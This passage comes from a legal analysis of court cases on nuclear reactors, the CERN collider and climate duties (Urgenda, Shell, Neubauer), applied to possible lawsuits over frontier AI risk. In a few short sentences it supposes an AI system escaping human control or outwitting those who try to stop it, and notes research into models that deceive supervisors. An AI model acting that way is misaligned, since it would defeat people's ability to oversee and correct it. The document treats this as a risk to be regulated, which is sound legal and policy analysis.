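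Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the eight dissenters, objected that the residents had to prove the danger before a court would hear their evidence of it. He pointed out that the authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people living closest to the plant, which suggested that officials expected some accidents to affect those people alone. He asked whether residents had to be irradiated before they could use a legal remedy.

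Neighbours of another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, had more detailed evidence. The Institute for Applied Ecology in Darmstadt compared their plant with modern reactors of the same type in central Europe. It reported in 1997 that back-up components were too close together and lacked fire protection, that the emergency cooling and power systems were inadequate, and that the plant was more vulnerable to a plane crash. In its view, the Swiss licence accepted risks that other countries would no longer tolerate. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, split fifteen to fifteen on whether this evidence was enough, and its acting president used his casting vote against the residents.

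The residents lost again, by twelve votes to five, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). The judges noted that the government had relied on a nuclear inspectorate and an expert commission, both independent of the operator, and that international inspectors had since been largely satisfied with the plant. Because many of the residents' arguments applied to every nuclear plant, the judges thought they were really contesting nuclear energy itself, and that each state should decide democratically how to regulate it. Trechsel (1996), a member of the Commission, had expressed a similar view in the Mühleberg case in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*, calling the licensing of a nuclear plant a matter of national importance and heated public debate.

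The five dissenting judges replied that nobody can prove that an accident at an inherently dangerous installation is imminent. They said past catastrophes had been unforeseeable, or at any rate unforeseen. The same is true of an AI catastrophe, at least one in which a system escapes human control without warning.

Both judgments concern access to a court under Article 6, which a claimant would not need to invoke if national courts could already review the government's conduct. But in the Beznau case the European Court of Human Rights applied the same reasoning to Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. It held that the link was too remote for the residents even to have an arguable claim that the licensing decision violated their right to life. A government defending its AI policy would cite that holding.

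It could also cite the Swiss government's treatment of the Austrian objectors to Beznau. The government held that they had no right to take part in the licensing procedure, because the plant did not expose them to a significantly higher risk than the general population. AI has no equivalent of the inner zone around a nuclear plant, where officials hand out iodine tablets, so practically everyone is in the Austrians' position.

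### Kalkar and the risk that remains

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in 1978 and treated it as a question about the powers of parliament. A farmer was challenging a construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. The administrative court hearing his case doubted that the 1959 Atomic Energy Act could authorise a reactor with such far-reaching consequences, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

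The judges upheld the Act. They said parliament itself had to make the fundamental decision about nuclear energy, because of its effects on citizens, and had done so by passing the Act. As long as nobody could know whether breeder reactors would prove a benefit or a danger, parliament and the government bore the political responsibility for choosing, and courts should not choose for them. If later developments undermined the original decision, however, the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider it.

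The judges also had to decide how safe a reactor must be. The Act allowed a permit only if the operator had taken the precautions required by the current state of science and technology. The judges approved of this open wording because it made the standard rise with knowledge. They refused to demand absolute certainty, which would have ruled out almost every technology. Under their test of practical reason, the damage had to be practically impossible according to current knowledge. Any uncertainty beyond that point is a residual risk that nobody in a society built on science and technology can escape and that all citizens must bear.

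A government could call AI catastrophe a residual risk, but under Kalkar a risk is residual only if it remains after the operator has taken every precaution that current knowledge requires, so someone must first have examined the danger. A claimant could add that no parliament has taken a fundamental decision to accept the risk of losing control of AI. This second argument is weaker because a reactor needs a state permit, which requires a statute, whereas a company can usually train an AI model without a permit.

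The Kalkar reactor was completed but never ran. The regional government refused to license its operation, and the federal government abandoned it in 1991.

### The black-hole theory

CERN's Large Hadron Collider accelerates two beams of protons around a 27-kilometre tunnel and smashes them together. According to some theories in which space has extra dimensions, such collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. Critics feared that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and slowly consume the planet.

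CERN's main reply was that the experiment already happens in nature. Cosmic rays strike the Earth and the stars with at least as much energy, and both have survived. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) estimates that more than ten trillion comparable natural experiments take place in the universe every second. The argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano tried to address this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole and have also survived.

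In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson, an American law professor, describes how this conclusion was worded more strongly as it moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that there was no conceivable danger, and the committee above it declared that any possibility of danger had been excluded. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga then published two objections, including that smaller black holes might pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered his other objection within three weeks but did not mention this one.

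### The collider lawsuits

Opponents of the collider sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN, as an intergovernmental organisation, has immunity there. In Hawaii, two men argued that the US government should have assessed the environmental impact before helping to fund the collider. The judge treated the scientific disagreement with respect, but held that American involvement was too slight for the statute requiring such assessments to apply.

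Markus Goritschnig complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Austria, a CERN member, and asked for interim measures, which are urgent orders that preserve the situation while a case is pending. The Court refused on 29 August 2008, about two weeks before the collider's first beam circulated. Johnson describes the refusal as a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. The Court had also refused to stop the Beznau reactor, then closed for maintenance, from restarting before judgment. Neither refusal settled a point of law about future disasters, but a claimant seeking interim measures to halt the training of an AI model could expect little from the Court.

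The only detailed ruling came from Germany. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the collider could, in the worst case, destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted Germany to use its membership of CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached, at least until someone had disproved the danger empirically. After the administrative courts rejected her claim, she complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that Germany was violating her right to life.

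Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case in February 2010, but it stated some principles that were very favourable to people in her position (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The court said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be practically impossible according to current science and technology. If there is an intelligible way for a catastrophe to happen, and scientists are discussing it or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the activity, it must stop doing so.

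The woman lost because she had not shown that there was any danger to which these principles could apply. She could not discharge that burden by calling on the government to refute a warning. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, a claimant must:

- give a coherent account of how the activity could cause the harm;
- argue at the technical level of the field, and deal with attempts to refute the account;
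- avoid supporting assumptions that contradict established knowledge;
- avoid a chain of events invented for the occasion, which nobody could test independently.

Part of her account depended on an "atto-quasar" and on superfluidity. She admitted that nobody had published these ideas or worked them out even in outline. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

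The judges refused to relax these requirements even though the alleged harm was the end of the world. Relaxing them would let anyone stop any experiment by predicting a large enough disaster, and officials could not tell warnings they should investigate from unfounded predictions. The judges distinguished Kalkar, where everyone agreed that radioactivity kills and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

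The courts also left the scientific controversy to the government, which must gather information widely and consider every tenable view but may then rely on established science. A court checks only whether the government did this responsibly. The German government had concluded that the collider was safe, and even the dissenting scientists claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The German parliament's research service had also examined the question, in Lübbert's *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008). A later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia, covered in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, relied on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008.

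### Judging the experts instead of the physics

That reliance on CERN troubles Johnson. He wrote before the German decision, when no court had reached the merits, and wanted to prepare judges for the next such case. He said it might involve artificially intelligent machines, among other things.

He thinks the usual methods fail when the alleged harm is the destruction of the planet. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction weighs the harm to each side, but no delay to an experiment can outweigh the loss of the Earth. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so an unlimited harm justifies a ban however unlikely it is. Expert witnesses cannot settle the question, because every physicist has a stake in the outcome, either a career or a fear of dying.

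Johnson would have judges examine how the safety assessment was produced. They would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain mistakes, whether the organisation was credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence affected the result. A judge can investigate much of this without understanding black holes. In the CERN case, for example, a judge could notice that the conclusion became more certain without new evidence, and that the laboratory was assessing its own machine.

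American courts have some power to stop an activity merely because it is too risky, though they seldom use it. Johnson's best example is a 1946 case in which a railway obtained an injunction against a Kentucky coal mine because the removal of the mine's underground pillars threatened to send landslides onto the track.

His four questions are a sensible way to expose a poor safety review, but a judge cannot use them to estimate how likely the disaster is, because a biased laboratory may still be right. They fit best where a claimant asks for a new, independent assessment, and they give much less support to an order stopping the activity. A German judge would also have to reconcile them with the rule that weighing the science is the government's job.

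### How an AI claim compares

The Swiss government could rely on inspectors who were independent of the plant's operator and knew the plant well. Knowledge about the collider was more concentrated, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, but the arguments on both sides appeared in papers that outsiders could check. AI companies keep much of what they know about their most capable models to themselves. Government institutes test some of these models, usually with the developer's cooperation. Courts deferred to the authorities in the earlier cases because the authorities had expert assessments to support them, so a government that has commissioned none has a weaker claim to deference.

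Safety reviewers also examined the feared disasters at the reactors and the collider and concluded that they would not happen. AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but there is no accepted method for showing that a much more capable system will stay under control. They also have no natural evidence comparable to the white dwarfs, because no such system has ever occurred in nature.

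Finally, the power companies and CERN denied that there was a serious danger, whereas Druzin and colleagues count Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have voiced concern about an existential threat from AI. In the German case, the judges said that isolated warnings do not oblige a state to investigate further. Warnings from the heads of leading developers would be hard to describe as isolated.

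A claimant would still have to describe how the catastrophe could happen. A claim that someone could use a model to help make a known pathogen would probably meet the German requirements, because experts can test each step. A claim that a future system could outwit everyone who tries to stop it is easier to challenge on the ground that nobody can check it independently, although researchers can at least test whether current models deceive their supervisors or evade controls.

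A claimant who passes the first stage with a coherent account must still show that the state has breached its duty to protect life. German courts find a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of their aim. Opponents of the collider never reached this second stage.

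## Urgenda and a state's share of a global danger

Opponents of the Swiss reactors and the collider lost largely because governments could cite experts who found those machines safe. Urgenda, a Dutch sustainability foundation, did not face that obstacle, because the Dutch state agreed that climate change threatened its residents' lives and that it had to help prevent climate change. The state denied, however, that human rights law required it to act or determined how fast it must do so. The courts therefore had to decide what one state owes its residents when the whole world causes the danger. A person suing over AI would need an answer to the same question, and would probably have to prove the danger as well.

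### The case in three courts

According to Linklaters' *Climate Litigation*, Urgenda wrote to the Dutch state in November 2012 to demand that the Netherlands emit at least 25% less greenhouse gas in 2020 than in 1990, and sued a year later. Urgenda says 886 people joined the suit as co-plaintiffs.

The District Court in The Hague ordered the 25% cut in June 2015. It held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the European Convention, because a foundation cannot be a victim of climate change. The judges relied instead on the duty of care in Dutch tort law, and on criteria from a 1965 case about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café. Under those criteria, a court considers how likely and serious an accident is, and how much trouble it would be to prevent. The state had not argued that a larger cut would be an undue burden, but the judges ordered only 25% because they thought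 anything above that was for the government to decide.

In October 2018 the Court of Appeal upheld the order on a different basis. It reasoned that Dutch law, not the Convention, determines who may sue in a Dutch court, and the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation defend interests that many people share. Every resident could invoke the rights to life and to private and family life (Articles 2 and 8), so Urgenda could do so on their behalf. The court found that people already alive would suffer the effects of climate change, so it did not need to consider future generations.

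The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the state's final appeal on 20 December 2019, leaving the government a year to comply with the order. The government narrowly did so, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

### A distant danger to everyone

The state argued that climate change was too general a danger to count as a real and immediate risk. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that a risk is immediate if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm will not occur for decades. It cited the European Court's judgments on the Istanbul rubbish tip and the *Taşkın* gold mine, where the harm could have been years away.

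Neither precedent fits perfectly. The methane in Istanbul could have exploded on any day, whereas dangerous warming builds up slowly, and the European Court decided *Taşkın* under Article 8 only. In the Land of Fires case, the Court has since treated closeness in time as one element of an imminent risk to life. The better defence of the Dutch reading is that a state that waits until the harm is close can no longer prevent it, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and today's emissions take thirty to forty years to have their full warming effect.

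Someone suing over AI could make a similar argument about models that anyone can download. Once a developer has published such a model, nobody can recall the copies, so the time to prevent its misuse is before publication. The claimant would still have to show that the misuse was likely enough to count as a real risk.

The state also objected that the Convention protects individuals and not society as a whole. The judges answered that Articles 2 and 8 can protect the population at large, and that they protect every resident of a region endangered by an environmental hazard. They relied on Italian cases about uncollected waste around Naples and pollution from a steelworks in Taranto. Residents there faced more pollution than people elsewhere, however, whereas a global danger does not put everyone in a country at greater risk than people elsewhere. The reply is that protection should not shrink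 as the number of people in danger grows. This is a persuasive reading of the right to life, but it helped Urgenda only because Dutch law let it sue for the whole population. The Supreme Court accepted that Urgenda itself could not have complained to the Strasbourg court.

### Why a small share was no defence

The Netherlands emits a small part of the world's greenhouse gases, and the state argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature. The Netherlands ranked 34th of 208 countries by total emissions, but only nine of the countries above it emitted more per person.

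The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that each state must do its part, even if its share of emissions is small. The UN climate convention requires all parties to act according to their responsibilities and capabilities, and general international law requires states not to harm one another. When several states pollute a river, each is responsible for its own discharge, and the court applied the same principle to the atmosphere. It added that if a small share were a defence, almost every state could use it. The appeal court had already pointed out that Urgenda could not bring all the emitting states before a Dutch court.

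The judges also relied on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. Every tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more of the budget, so "no reduction is negligible".

Critics can fairly object that this mixes two kinds of duty. A state owes its duties under the climate convention to other states, but it owes its duties under Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights to its residents, and a Dutch cut in emissions by itself makes no Dutch resident noticeably safer. The judges answered that the European Convention must protect people effectively, which is impossible against a global danger unless courts can hold each state to its part. The duty therefore makes most sense where other states have accepted their own parts.

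The state had also warned that companies would move production abroad, but the appeal court found no evidence for this. The state further argued that other EU countries would use the emission permits Dutch companies no longer needed. The court rejected this argument because the state could not simply assume that other member states would do less to cut emissions than the Netherlands.

### How the judges arrived at 25%

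No treaty obliged the Netherlands to make a 25% cut. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands conceded that dividing the effort among countries is a political matter, and that a court may fix a state's minimum share only in clear-cut cases. It considered this such a case, for the following reasons:

1. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, described a scenario with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In it, developed countries as a group would emit 25–40% less in 2020 than in 1990.
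2. Governments endorsed that range at one climate conference after another. Their resolutions were not binding, but the European Court takes account of such "common ground" when it interprets the Convention.
3. The range applied to developed countries as a group, but the state gave no good reason why the Netherlands, which is rich and has high emissions per person, should do less than the group.
4. The state had itself aimed for 30% until 2011. A minister wrote in 2009 that developed countries had to cut by 25–40% to keep the 2°C target credible. The government then switched to an EU-wide target of 20% without any scientific justification.
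5. By the state's own calculation, a straight path to its later targets, 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050, would have required 28% by 2020.

The judges then chose the bottom of the range and left any deeper cut to the government. The gap was small, since by the time of the appeal ruling forecasters expected a cut of 23%, with a margin of 19–27%.

The state's best objection to this derivation was that the IPCC's next report, in 2013–2014, contained no target for 2020 and described several ways to limit warming to 2°C, some with later emissions cuts. But most of these relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that no existing technology could achieve, and the judges thought it irresponsible to plan on that basis.

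The objection that governments had deliberately kept their conference resolutions non-binding is harder to dismiss. If courts use such statements to set legal minimums, governments may become more careful about making them. The court replied that it was using the resolutions only as evidence of what protecting people required, not enforcing them. The resolutions alone would be a weak basis for the ruling, but the government's own conduct strengthens it considerably, because the government had accepted the figure, abandoned it and then failed to explain how a slower path could be safe.

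### An order that left the means open

Finally, the state argued that the order breached the separation of powers. Under earlier Dutch case law, a court cannot order parliament to legislate, because elected politicians decide whether to pass a law and because a judgment binds only the parties, whereas a statute binds everyone. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that these reasons rule out only an order to pass legislation with particular content. A court may order the state to reach a result and let the state choose the measures. It may also declare that the absence of legislation is unlawful.

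The state replied that many of the possible measures would require legislation anyway. The percentage is arguably the main political choice itself, since it determines how much people must pay now to reduce a later danger. The judges answered that the Dutch constitution requires them to apply the Convention even against the government, and that politicians remain free to choose as long as they meet the legal minimum. This answer works only if the minimum doesn't come from the judges' own preferences, so the order depended on outside support for the 25% figure.

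### Shell and the missing percentage

A later Dutch climate order, which lacked that support, failed on appeal. In 2021, in a suit by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030 (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order, although it agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. It derived the duty from tort law, interpreted in light of human rights, and held that the duty goes beyond complying with existing climate legislation.

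Shell already planned to cut the emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys by slightly more than Milieudefensie wanted, so the dispute was mainly about the emissions from customers burning the fuel Shell sells. The Hague Court of Appeal found that a 45% cut was a world average for all sectors and could not simply be applied to one company. For example, if Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, the emissions attributed to Shell would rise while the world's might fall.

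The court then looked for a percentage specific to oil and gas, but the estimates ranged from about 28% to 52% for oil and from 30% to 50% for gas. The precautionary principle did not help Milieudefensie because, in the court's view, it covers uncertainty about an activity's effects and does not allow a judge to ignore uncertainty about which standard applies to a private company.

The judges also doubted that the order would work. About two-thirds of the customer emissions came from fuel that Shell bought from other producers and resold. Shell could have complied by reselling less, and other traders would probably have taken over those sales. The court accepted the point in *Urgenda* that every reduction helps, but was not persuaded that limiting one company's sales would produce any reduction.

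The Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) maintains that a specific percentage has a solid legal basis, while Shell (2026) considers the appeal ruling correct. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) predicted an advisory opinion from the court's Advocate General in late 2026 or early 2027 and a judgment by the third quarter of 2027. Neither seems to have appeared yet.

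Milieudefensie has filed a second suit against Shell, over its plans for oil and gas production, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell over announced plans* (2026). Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* that a Paris court ruled in June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its fuels. Courts thus seem more willing to recognise a company's responsibility than to quantify it.

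### Britain, the Netherlands and the share of AI risk

Suppose a British resident and a Dutch resident each sue their own government for failing to regulate frontier AI. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London, while no frontier developer is based in the Netherlands.

The British claim would be closer to *Urgenda*, because part of the danger arises on British territory, where the state can inspect the company and set conditions for its work. If the government argued that American and Chinese companies would continue anyway, the claimant could answer that each state is responsible for what happens under its own control.

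Whether British regulation would also reduce the danger depends on how the risks combine. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one state eliminated the risk from its developer, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. These percentages are invented, but small independent risks do add up in almost the same way as emissions. AI risk can therefore be divided among states in principle, although most states would have a share of zero.

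The calculation is wrong if the risks are not independent. A regulated company might move its researchers and computing abroad, or a competitor might hire the researchers, and the total risk would then barely change. The order against Shell failed for the same reason. A British claimant would therefore do better to ask for safety measures that a company could adopt while continuing its work than for a halt that would lead others to replace it.

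The Dutch claimant would have a harder case, since none of the risk from training frontier models arises on Dutch territory. But the climate convention divides the effort by capability as well as by responsibility, and the Netherlands has an unusual capability. The Dutch company ASML is the only established supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, on which developers train their models. A claimant could compare ASML with Shell. The Hague court said that Shell is not liable for its customers' lawful acts, but that its duty regarding its own conduct can extend to the emissions from the fuel it sells. The argument that others would step in is also weaker here, because a rival could not quickly replace ASML. But advanced chips have many harmless uses, so restricting the machines would be a blunt way to make AI safer.

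A country with neither an AI developer nor a crucial supplier could still protect its residents through domestic measures, such as requiring laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders or making the power grid harder to attack. The judges in *Urgenda* did not accept adaptation, such as higher dikes, as a substitute for cutting emissions. For a country with no AI developers to regulate, however, comparable protective measures might make up most of its share of the responsibility. These measures would help against misuse but do little about a system that escaped human control elsewhere.

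Urgenda rested partly on a treaty, joined by nearly every state, under which each must contribute to solving the climate problem. No comparable treaty divides responsibility for AI risk, so all three claims would lack that support.

### What could replace the 25%

After *Urgenda* and the Shell ruling, a usable minimum would need support from both experts and governments and would have to apply to the particular state being sued. The most obvious numbers in AI law are the training-computation thresholds that the EU and California use to decide which models their rules cover. But these thresholds don't specify how safe a model must be, and they become outdated as developers learn to do more with the same computation.

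A maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe would be a closer equivalent of the 25% emissions cut. Nuclear regulators use such targets for severe reactor accidents. Engineers can estimate this probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI system escaping control. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments including the British and the Dutch said they would work towards identifying thresholds for severe AI risks, but they did not set any there.

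The best available substitute is probably a short list of practices, such as testing models independently before release, protecting them against theft, and reporting serious incidents. A judge could check whether a state requires these practices. But a Dutch court that ordered parliament to make them compulsory would come close to dictating the content of a law, which *Urgenda* forbids. It could more safely declare that the lack of any such requirements is unlawful.

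A claimant could also use the government's own promises. In 2024 the British government announced that it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. If it abandoned that plan without explaining why its residents would still be safe, this would resemble the Dutch government's retreat from its 30% target. The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch target rested on a published scientific scenario, while the British government did not specify what its requirements would achieve.

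The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a state that does nothing against a danger of this kind breaches its duty, even without a figure for the minimum it must do. That would help a claimant against a government with no AI safety measures, if the court accepted that the danger was real. A case against a government with a few weak rules would be harder to win, because the court would have no agreed minimum to measure them against.

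## Neubauer and the protection of future freedom

Dutch judges could order a specific emissions cut because experts and governments had both endorsed the figure. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a climate statute on 24 March 2021 without ordering any percentage, in a case known by the name of one complainant, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. The court rejected the claim that Germany was failing to protect life and health. It accepted the less familiar argument that the statute allowed so many emissions before 2030 that parliament might later have to restrict everyone's freedom drastically. Someone suing over AI would probably begin with the duty to protect life, although the complainants in Neubauer won on future freedom.

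### The statute and its challengers

The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and set annual limits for the sectors of the economy until then. It rested on a commitment to reach climate neutrality, or net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, by 2050. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set falling annual limits by ordinance in 2025.

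Thirty people in Germany, many of them minors, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal filed complaints. Two environmental associations also filed one as "advocates of nature", but the court dismissed the associations' complaint because the German constitution, the Basic Law, gives associations no such standing.

The individual complainants in Germany had fewer difficulties. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that complainants need not be worse affected than everyone else, as long as their own rights are at stake. Nobody could assert rights for people not yet born, but these complainants might live to suffer the damage themselves. A future harm could already violate their rights, at least where nobody could later reverse the course of events. A German resident who feared an AI catastrophe could therefore probably overcome the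 objection that the danger threatens everyone.

### Why the claim to protection failed

Article 2(2) of the Basic Law protects life and physical integrity. The judges held that it obliges the state to protect people from climate change, even though Germany cannot stop climate change alone. But they reviewed the state's performance only loosely, because there are many ways to protect people and parliament must choose among them. The court finds a breach of this duty only in the following cases:

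- the state has taken no precautions at all;
- its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for achieving the necessary protection;
- its measures fall significantly short of that protection.

The judges explained that a strategy would be manifestly unsuitable if it reduced emissions without aiming at climate neutrality, because warming continues until emissions reach that level. A strategy would be completely inadequate if it let climate change run its course and relied on adaptation, such as flood defences and greener cities. The German statute avoided both mistakes.

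The complainants argued that it still fell significantly short because warming of more than 1.5°C would be dangerous. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that scientists can compare the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C, but deciding how much warming to accept involves a value judgment. Parliament could adopt the limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, "well below 2°C" and preferably 1.5°C, and rely on adaptation to reduce the remaining danger to health. According to two studies, existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52% by 2030, but the government still had time to close the gap.

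A state could pass this test with rather weak AI rules. The claimant's best argument would be that the rules could not work even if everyone obeyed them. For example, rules that only punished people for misusing AI would not address a system that escaped control without anyone misusing it. The aim of a suitable strategy is harder to define, because AI safety has no agreed end point comparable to climate neutrality.

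The judges also repeated a principle from the collider case, that fundamental rights oblige the state to prevent environmental destruction "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". They found that Germany had not breached this duty, because it had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a statute with concrete targets.

### Complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal

The court left open whether Germany owes a duty of protection to people abroad. It thought such a duty conceivable, since Germany produces just under 2% of the world's annual emissions and so contributes to the harm. But protecting people in Bangladesh also depends on what adaptation there could achieve, and Germany cannot build dykes or move settlements in Bangladesh. The court therefore couldn't assess whether German emissions cuts fell significantly short of protecting people there. Even if the duty existed, Germany would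 have met it through its international commitments and the laws that carry them out.

The argument from future freedom did not help these complainants either, because later German restrictions on emissions would not apply to them. For the same reason, it would not help most foreigners who sued a state over an AI developer on its territory.

### How present emissions restrict later freedom

Article 20a of the Basic Law requires the state to protect the natural conditions that life depends on, for present and future generations. It sets a national objective, not an individual right, so nobody can bring a constitutional complaint on that basis alone. But the Federal Constitutional Court held that the article binds parliament and that judges can enforce its limits. The court reasoned that elections encourage politicians to neglect distant problems, and that the people who will suffer most cannot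 yet vote. Parliament may decide, within limits, how much warming to allow, but it had chosen the Paris target, and the court treated that target as binding until parliament openly chose another.

From there, the judges reasoned as follows:

1. Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and nobody can yet remove the gas on a large scale. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget.
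2. Each tonne that the law allows now leaves less for later.
3. As the budget shrinks, the duty under Article 20a weighs more heavily against activities that cause emissions, so the constitution itself will require stricter limits on them.
4. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so such limits could affect practically every freedom.

A law that allows emissions today therefore has what the judges called an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom after 2030. Under this doctrine of intertemporal freedom, the state must justify that effect now, while it can still change course. The law must be compatible with Article 20a and proportionate. Proportionality means that one generation may not use up much of the carbon budget while making little effort to reduce emissions, and leave the next with drastic cuts.

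The doctrine led the court to examine the statute more closely, because a state must show that its restrictions on freedom are proportionate, even though a person asking for protection would have to prove an extreme failure. Jahn (2022) criticises this reasoning as distributive justice disguised as a defensive right. The criticism has some merit, because dividing a budget between generations is a question of fair shares. But the judges had a legal reason for treating the later restrictions as the state's own acts, since the constitution would oblige parliament to impose them.

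### The carbon budget

The court took its figures from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of experts. The council took the world's remaining carbon budget for a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C and allotted Germany 1.1% of it, equal to the country's share of the world's population. This left Germany 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide to emit from 2020 onwards.

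The limits in the statute added up to about 7 gigatonnes by 2030, but that total included other greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88% of German emissions, so the calculation runs:

| Quantity | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| National carbon budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| Carbon dioxide allowed until 2030 (7 × 0.88) | about 6.2 |
| Left after 2030 (6.7 − 6.2) | about 0.5 |

In the judges' rounder figures, the statutory limits allowed "a good 6" gigatonnes and left less than 1. In 2030 Germany could still be emitting up to 45% as much as in 1990, or roughly half a gigatonne of carbon dioxide a year, so the remainder would barely last another year. The true position was worse, because the limits left out land use and Germany's share of international flights and shipping. To stay within the budget, Germany would have had to make what the complainants called an "emergency stop", becoming climate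 neutral soon after 2030 while many people still depended on fossil fuels for heating, transport and work.

But the Federal Constitutional Court did not treat 6.7 gigatonnes as a legal limit. The IPCC had warned that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the global budget by 400 gigatonnes. Germany's 1.1% share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its whole budget. Population is also only one way to divide the budget among countries. The court therefore could not find that the emissions allowed until 2030 breached Article 20a.

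Uncertainty about the remaining carbon budget did not excuse parliament from preparing, because the budget could turn out to be smaller than estimated as well as larger. The judges found the statute unconstitutional only because it failed to say in enough detail how emissions would fall after 2030. They gave the example that if people know early that transport must produce very low emissions from a certain date, companies can develop alternatives and workers can take travel into account when choosing jobs. The limits up to 2030 remained in force, and parliament had until the end of 2022 to regulate the later years. It had to set the permitted emissions, or the main criteria for determining them, itself, because decisions of this importance require public debate. Parliament also tightened the 2030 target, although the court had not required it.

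### Attempts to extend the doctrine

In January 2022 the court refused to hear complaints, mostly from young people, against several German federal states over their climate laws. It held that a legislature interferes with future freedom in this way only if it allows emissions that count against a budget it must itself keep to. Neither the Basic Law nor federal law had given the states such budgets, so it was not enough to show that a state should do more.

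Legal scholars have asked whether the doctrine applies to other burdens that one generation leaves to the next. Kirchhof (2022), in *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung*, discusses it in relation to social security and public debt as well as the climate. Max Planck Law's *Climate Protection, the German Federal Constitutional Court, and the Future* (2023) asks whether individuals could use the doctrine to control the future of the welfare state.

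A student challenged Germany's 2025 pension package, arguing that he was paying contributions without being able to expect equivalent benefits later. On 26 January 2026, the court refused to hear his complaint. According to Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026), the judges clarified the doctrine in their refusal and left the 2021 criteria in place.

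A later parliament can change pension contributions, benefits or the retirement age, but it cannot take back emissions. Demographers can, however, forecast the burden of an ageing population fairly well, and a statute determines how it is shared. If intertemporal freedom does not cover pensions, it is unlikely to cover the much less predictable burdens that AI might cause.

In February 2026 the court also declined to hear a complaint about the shutdown of Germany's nuclear power plants (1 BvR 2282/23). Such a complaint does not fit the 2021 reasoning well, because closing a plant does not itself permit any emissions, and its effect on the carbon budget depends on what replaces the electricity.

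In 2024 parliament amended the climate statute, weakening the limits for individual sectors and letting the government wait for two successive years of unfavourable forecasts before it must act. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Neubauer, have challenged the amendment. Their complaint was still pending on 20 July 2026, when their lawyers, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), made a further submission arguing that a new heating law illustrates how the amendment has weakened climate policy. In a parallel complaint, Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026) make a similar argument about the provision on when the government must act.

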